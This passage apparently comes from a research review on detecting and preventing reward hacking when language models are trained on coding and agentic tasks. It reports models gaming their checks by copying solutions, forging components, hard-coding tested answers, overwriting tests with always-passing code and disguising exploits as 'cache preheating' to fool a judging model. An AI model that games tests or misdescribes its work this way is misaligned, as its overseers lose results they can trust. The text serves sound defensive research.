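If a hidden test checked something that the reference solution added, the engineers had to mention it in the instructions without explaining how the reference did it. They did not change tests to match the instructions, and they discarded tasks whose tests were at fault. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference, then wrote a solution from the revised instructions. The team kept the revision only if that solution passed.

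The team also cut off the agents' internet access, except for the connection to the model. Before this, one model had copied solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. Some agents then forged software components that they could no longer download. These forgeries passed in the agent's own environment but failed when the team graded the agent's changes in a clean copy.

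The repair reduced false rejections. Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, and every task has been solved by at least one tested system.

To look for false acceptances, Rajan sampled 100 of the repaired tasks and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack each one twice, once without seeing the tests and once with them. On 23 tasks, the model wrote a program that passed the official tests but failed an additional test that the reference solution passed. One program was a lookup table of the tested queries. Another was supposed to reject a whole class of unsafe arguments but rejected only the two that appeared in the tests. On another 35 tasks, a program passed the official tests, but Rajan could not determine whether it was correct.

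This is consistent with how the engineers worked. They had decided not to write new tests, so when they found tests that checked too little, they discarded 33 of the tasks and repaired one by adding a single check. Any lenient test that the audits missed stayed in the benchmark, and auditors reading the tests for gaps evidently missed many that an attacker could find in one or two attempts. Closing a gap was easier once Rajan had an exploit, and all 23 now have a test that blocks the exploit and accepts the reference.

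### Beyond coding tasks

Almost all of this evidence comes from code and other work on computers, where running a program can often show whether an answer is wrong. The methods may work less well for tasks such as writing a report or advising a customer, where it is harder to confirm either the attacker's success or an honest solution.

Rajan tested one partial exception, Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks ask for scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. An attacking agent had up to an hour per task to study the grading and try at least three lines of attack, though it could not read the tests. Its attacks failed on all 61 tasks it finished.

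Rajan also tested the graders by taking the correct results for 40 of the tasks, damaging them in known ways, and submitting them. Five graders accepted results that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows in each table and the smallest value, so it gave full marks when the locations the task required had been replaced with a marker meaning "not a number". The attacking agent had tried four of these five tasks and missed the fault in each.

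## Can small trial runs show what full training will exploit?

A small trial run can reveal a loophole, but a trial that reveals none is weak evidence that none exists. The designer trains the model briefly on the tasks, or uses a much smaller model, and reads the highest-scoring attempts to see how they earned their reward. Running held-out tests on the same attempts, as Zhao and colleagues did, shows whether the work is improving along with the score. The designer then fixes whatever the model exploited and repeats the trial.

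Unlike an attacking agent, the model in a trial is not told to cheat. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, including behaviour that nobody thought to look for, such as the meaningless code that Gaia2's verifier wrongly accepted.

### Behaviour that only training brings out

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes small trials in which the company trained a one-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. "Copper" appeared in 0.31% of the stories before training and in half of them after 45 steps. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to 47.7% in 100 steps. A designer who read 100 stories before training would have had an 85% chance of not seeing "Tuesday". A run of this kind took about 30 minutes and cost $0.64.

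Training can also produce wrong solutions that happen to fit the tests. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical task with two visible examples, 3 and 7, which both have the answer 1. During training, the model learned to return 1 for every number that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. Detectors that look for tampering missed the program because it didn't tamper with anything.

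### Trials that stop too early

Some loopholes take over only after a period in which models rarely try them. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. For about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new ones. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems legitimately. Then they began replacing the tests with print statements that always passed, and soon they did this most of the time.

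A 20-step trial would have ended during the honest phase. But a designer who also read the failed attempts from the first few steps would have anticipated the problem.

Gaming took much longer to appear in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), which trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. Sustained gaming began only around step 164. The pass rate on the full tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%.

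They also found a possible early warning. At each stage, they showed the model wrong solutions that the tests accepted, and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass, and how it exploited the tests. About 40 steps before sustained gaming began, the model became good at answering these questions. Among stages with less than 5% gaming, the average gaming rate 20 steps later was 37% if the model had answered well and 5% if it had answered badly.

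Repairs also need a new trial. When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the three loopholes partway through training, the model moved to the third. When they switched to a correct reward, gaming fell from 40% to 3% within 80 steps. After they restored the flawed tests, gaming returned in only 22 steps. The designer should therefore start each new trial, and the full training, from a model that has not learned the exploits.

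### Predicting when a known loophole will take over

A designer who knows about a loophole may want to estimate how long training can run before the loophole becomes a serious problem. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) presents a simulator for this. The paper defines the onset of gaming as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploit the loophole.

SimHack does not simulate the model's weights. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, exploit the loophole, or do neither. At each simulated step, it takes the prompts that the training plan schedules and draws random attempts from their probabilities. It then uses the results to update the probabilities for every prompt. In simplified form, the rule is

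new probability ∝ α × (old probability) + β

Here α strengthens or weakens behaviour the prompt already produces, while β can add behaviour the model has learned on other prompts. With α = 1.5 and β = 0.01, a 2% chance of an exploit becomes 4% before rescaling, and a zero chance becomes 1%. The software applies a similar rule to the log odds.

The values of α and β depend on which attempts earned more reward than others on the same prompt. SimHack learns this relationship from records of real training runs, called reference runs, by finding the settings that make the recorded behaviour most likely.

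Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs, with over 19 million attempts at programming problems, using models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. They planted one of two loopholes in each run. In 305 runs, the prompt mentioned a testing function without showing it, and the model could earn the reward by writing its own version that accepted any solution. In the other 20, the model could earn the reward just by passing the examples in the prompt, so it could store their answers instead of solving the problem.

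For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model under a single training plan, then predicted the onset for the larger model under eight plans. These plans varied the order of the prompts, the number of attempts per prompt, or the learning rate. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean that all eight plans were in the right order. Using five real runs of each plan to predict five others gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, so real runs of the same plan vary a lot.

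One of the eight plans had an error of exactly zero by both methods. Its runs probably never reached onset, in which case Deng and colleagues recorded the final step instead. Without that plan, the average error is 12.9%. All eight plans used the same loophole, so these figures don't measure accuracy on the other loophole.

How often a model exploited the loophole before training did not determine when gaming took over. A model with a higher initial rate could reach that point later than one with a lower rate, and the same model reached it at very different times under different training plans. More attempts per prompt could make gaming take over sooner, and starting with easy problems made it take over sooner than many other orders did. Prime Intellect found that common words usually took over sooner than rare ones, so the initial rate still helps predict the timing when everything else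 stays the same.

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four new orders for the prompts. In real training, exploitation began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. This delay gives the designer more useful training before the model exploits the loophole, but it doesn't remove the loophole.

SimHack saves computation only when the designer wants to compare at least three plans, because the ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for an average run of the larger model. It also needs the initial probabilities, for which Deng and colleagues sampled about a million attempts, about 17 times as many as in an average training run.

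SimHack predicts how known, detectable loopholes will spread on the same set of prompts. It does not discover unknown ones, because somebody must first write a detector that labels every attempt, and any exploit the detector misses counts as ordinary behaviour in the simulation.

### Repairing tasks while training continues

Since trials will miss some loopholes, the designer can keep looking for them during full training. Lu, Mao and colleagues automated this with software that checks the passing attempts after each step for signs such as altered tests, access to forbidden files, or a different result in a clean copy of the environment. For tasks with very few tests, it also runs the passing programs on new inputs and checks whether their outputs differ.

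When the software finds a suspicious attempt, a language model proposes a repair, which must pass checks similar to those in the hacker-fixer loop. The attempt keeps its reward so that the model being trained isn't rewarded for hiding its exploits better.

The main experiment used 256 coding tasks with eight kinds of planted flaw. The model had four billion parameters and had already been given 3,000 examples of gaming, so the figures do not show how common gaming would be in ordinary training. The last column gives the share of 120 new tasks that the trained model solved honestly at least once in eight attempts.

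| Repairs | Tasks repaired | Gaming during training | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Before training, one task at a time | 9 | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Before training, copied to similar tasks | 192 | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| During training, one task at a time | 81 | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| During training, copied to similar tasks | 256 | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Repairs made before training entirely missed two kinds of flaw, which repairs during training fixed as the model began to exploit them. In one, an object could be defined as equal to any other, so a wrong answer counted as correct. A strong attacker might have found these flaws earlier.

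The table also weakens the case against making repairs before training. Once the researchers copied repairs to similar tasks, repairing before training reduced gaming about as much as repairing during it. The remaining difference of five percentage points is only six of the 120 new tasks, and each condition had only one training run.

Another 32 tasks, including the one with 3 and 7, were flawed only in having too few tests. Adding tests during training cut gaming on these tasks from 22.3% to 2.1%. This worked partly because reference solutions supplied the right answers for the new inputs.

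If tasks are repaired too late, a model stops exploiting those tasks but can still exploit others. Lu, Mao and colleagues began repairing training tasks when a model was already gaming them in 88.3% of its attempts. The model stopped gaming those tasks within two steps. But on new tasks that still had loopholes, it exploited them in 85.7% of attempts after 80 more steps of training.

### Where to spend expensive checks

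Some checks, such as a very long test suite or an expert's review, take too many resources to run on every attempt. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out which attempts to check when the designer can check only some of them.

Their training method makes a group of attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose that k of 16 attempts pass the cheap check and the rest fail. The strength of reinforcement for each pass is

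√(15(16 − k)/(16k))

Each passing attempt has a value of 3.75 if it is the only one of 16 to pass, 0.56 if 12 pass, and zero if all 16 pass. A false acceptance therefore has the most influence when few other attempts pass, so Li and colleagues check the groups with the fewest passes first.

The size of the penalty for a caught exploit also matters. In Li and colleagues' programming tasks, a pass scored 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. If caught exploits also scored 0.5 and every pass in a group was an exploit, all the attempts would score the same and the model would learn nothing from them. Li and colleagues instead gave caught exploits −2.5, as far below a failure as a pass is above it. This discourages the exploit as strongly as the original reward would have encouraged it.

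The researchers started with a model that exploited a loophole in about a quarter of its attempts and trained it for 40 steps. Checking a third of the passes, starting with the groups that had the fewest, nearly eliminated gaming within about ten steps in all three runs. Checking randomly chosen groups with the same penalty left gaming at 36% to 52%, compared with 53% without checks. Checking a fifth of the passes was also enough, but a tenth was too few unless the researchers strengthened the corrections.

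In a second environment, where the model had to build arithmetic expressions, the method used 28% of the resource-intensive checks that checking every pass would require. The model's accuracy on new problems stayed within about two percentage points of its accuracy when every pass was checked.

Penalties can backfire if they depend on how an attempt looks. When Lu, Mao and colleagues penalised attempts that a language model judged suspicious from their code and written reasoning, the trained model learned to describe exploits as harmless steps such as "cache preheating", and gaming rose slightly to 39.6%. A penalty based on how the program behaved cut gaming to 0.14%.

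Li and colleagues assume that the expensive check is always right. Training would push the model towards any blind spot in that check. The method also starts from gaming that has already emerged, and they tested it only on models with three to four billion parameters.

### When one task accounts for all the gaming

An audit of Occamy-1.0, a model for office work, shows why designers should count exploits by task as well as by attempt. In *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*, the Accio Team (2026) first ran automatic detectors on complete records of the model's attempts. Reviewers then examined each attempt in context, gave suspicious ones a second review, and compared serious cases with the raw records of what the model did.

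The audit confirmed four cases of gaming in 4,352 attempts, or about 0.09%. All four came from repeated attempts at the same task, which suggests one faulty specification that could be repaired or removed, rather than an occasional tendency to cheat on any task. The team likewise blamed flaws in the tasks and grading rather than strategic deception by the model. The count is a minimum because it includes only cases where the auditors could link a specific action to manipulation of the grading.

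A rare exploit can also affect which tasks enter training. Designers often choose tasks that a model solves some of the time. The Accio Team describes a task that was impossible to solve as intended because it required a broken tool, but a model could still pass by reading the underlying database directly. Choosing tasks by pass rate would keep this one because of its loophole, and training would then reinforce the exploit.

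### What a clean trial is worth, and when to stop

A trial with a weak model may miss loopholes that take more skill to use, just as Rajan's weaker attacker missed many that a stronger one found. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found capability thresholds at which an agent's behaviour changed and its true performance fell sharply. So a sudden failure could still follow a series of clean trials with gradually stronger models.

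But a weak model may also cheat because the honest task is too hard for it. On easier problems, one of Wu and Tang's two models kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting the tests. SimHack successfully predicted a larger model's behaviour from a smaller one's, but for a loophole that both could use.

The number of attempts also limits what a small trial can show. If n independent attempts contain no exploit, the designer can be 95% confident that the exploit rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean attempts, the rate could still be 0.03%, or about 300 exploits in a training run of a million attempts. Lowering that upper limit to 0.05 expected exploits would take 60 million clean attempts, 60 times as many as the full run. Because sampling alone can't rule out a rare loophole, a trial must train the model for long enough to make rare behaviour common.

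*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that extending training on easy programming problems from 400 steps to 800 barely changed gaming rates. Once behaviour has settled, more training of the same kind may reveal little. But the model that Beigi and colleagues trained would also have looked settled during its long quiet period, so the designer needs a way to tell whether behaviour has actually settled.

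One way is to plant a rare loophole in a separate copy of the tasks and see how long the model takes to exploit it in most of its attempts. The copy has to be separate because an easy planted loophole could keep the model from finding the others. A reasonable rule is to stop testing when all of these conditions hold:

1. The trial uses the strongest model available, ideally the one that will go through full training.
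2. Since the last repair, a fresh copy of that model has trained for at least twice as long as the planted loophole took to spread.
3. That run has produced no new exploit on any task, and its reward and held-out scores have not drifted apart.

The rule combines results from separate experiments, and the factor of two is a judgment, not a measured threshold. A trial that passes justifies starting full training, but only with the expensive checks still running. A change to the model, its tools, the instructions or the tests is a reason to run the trial again.
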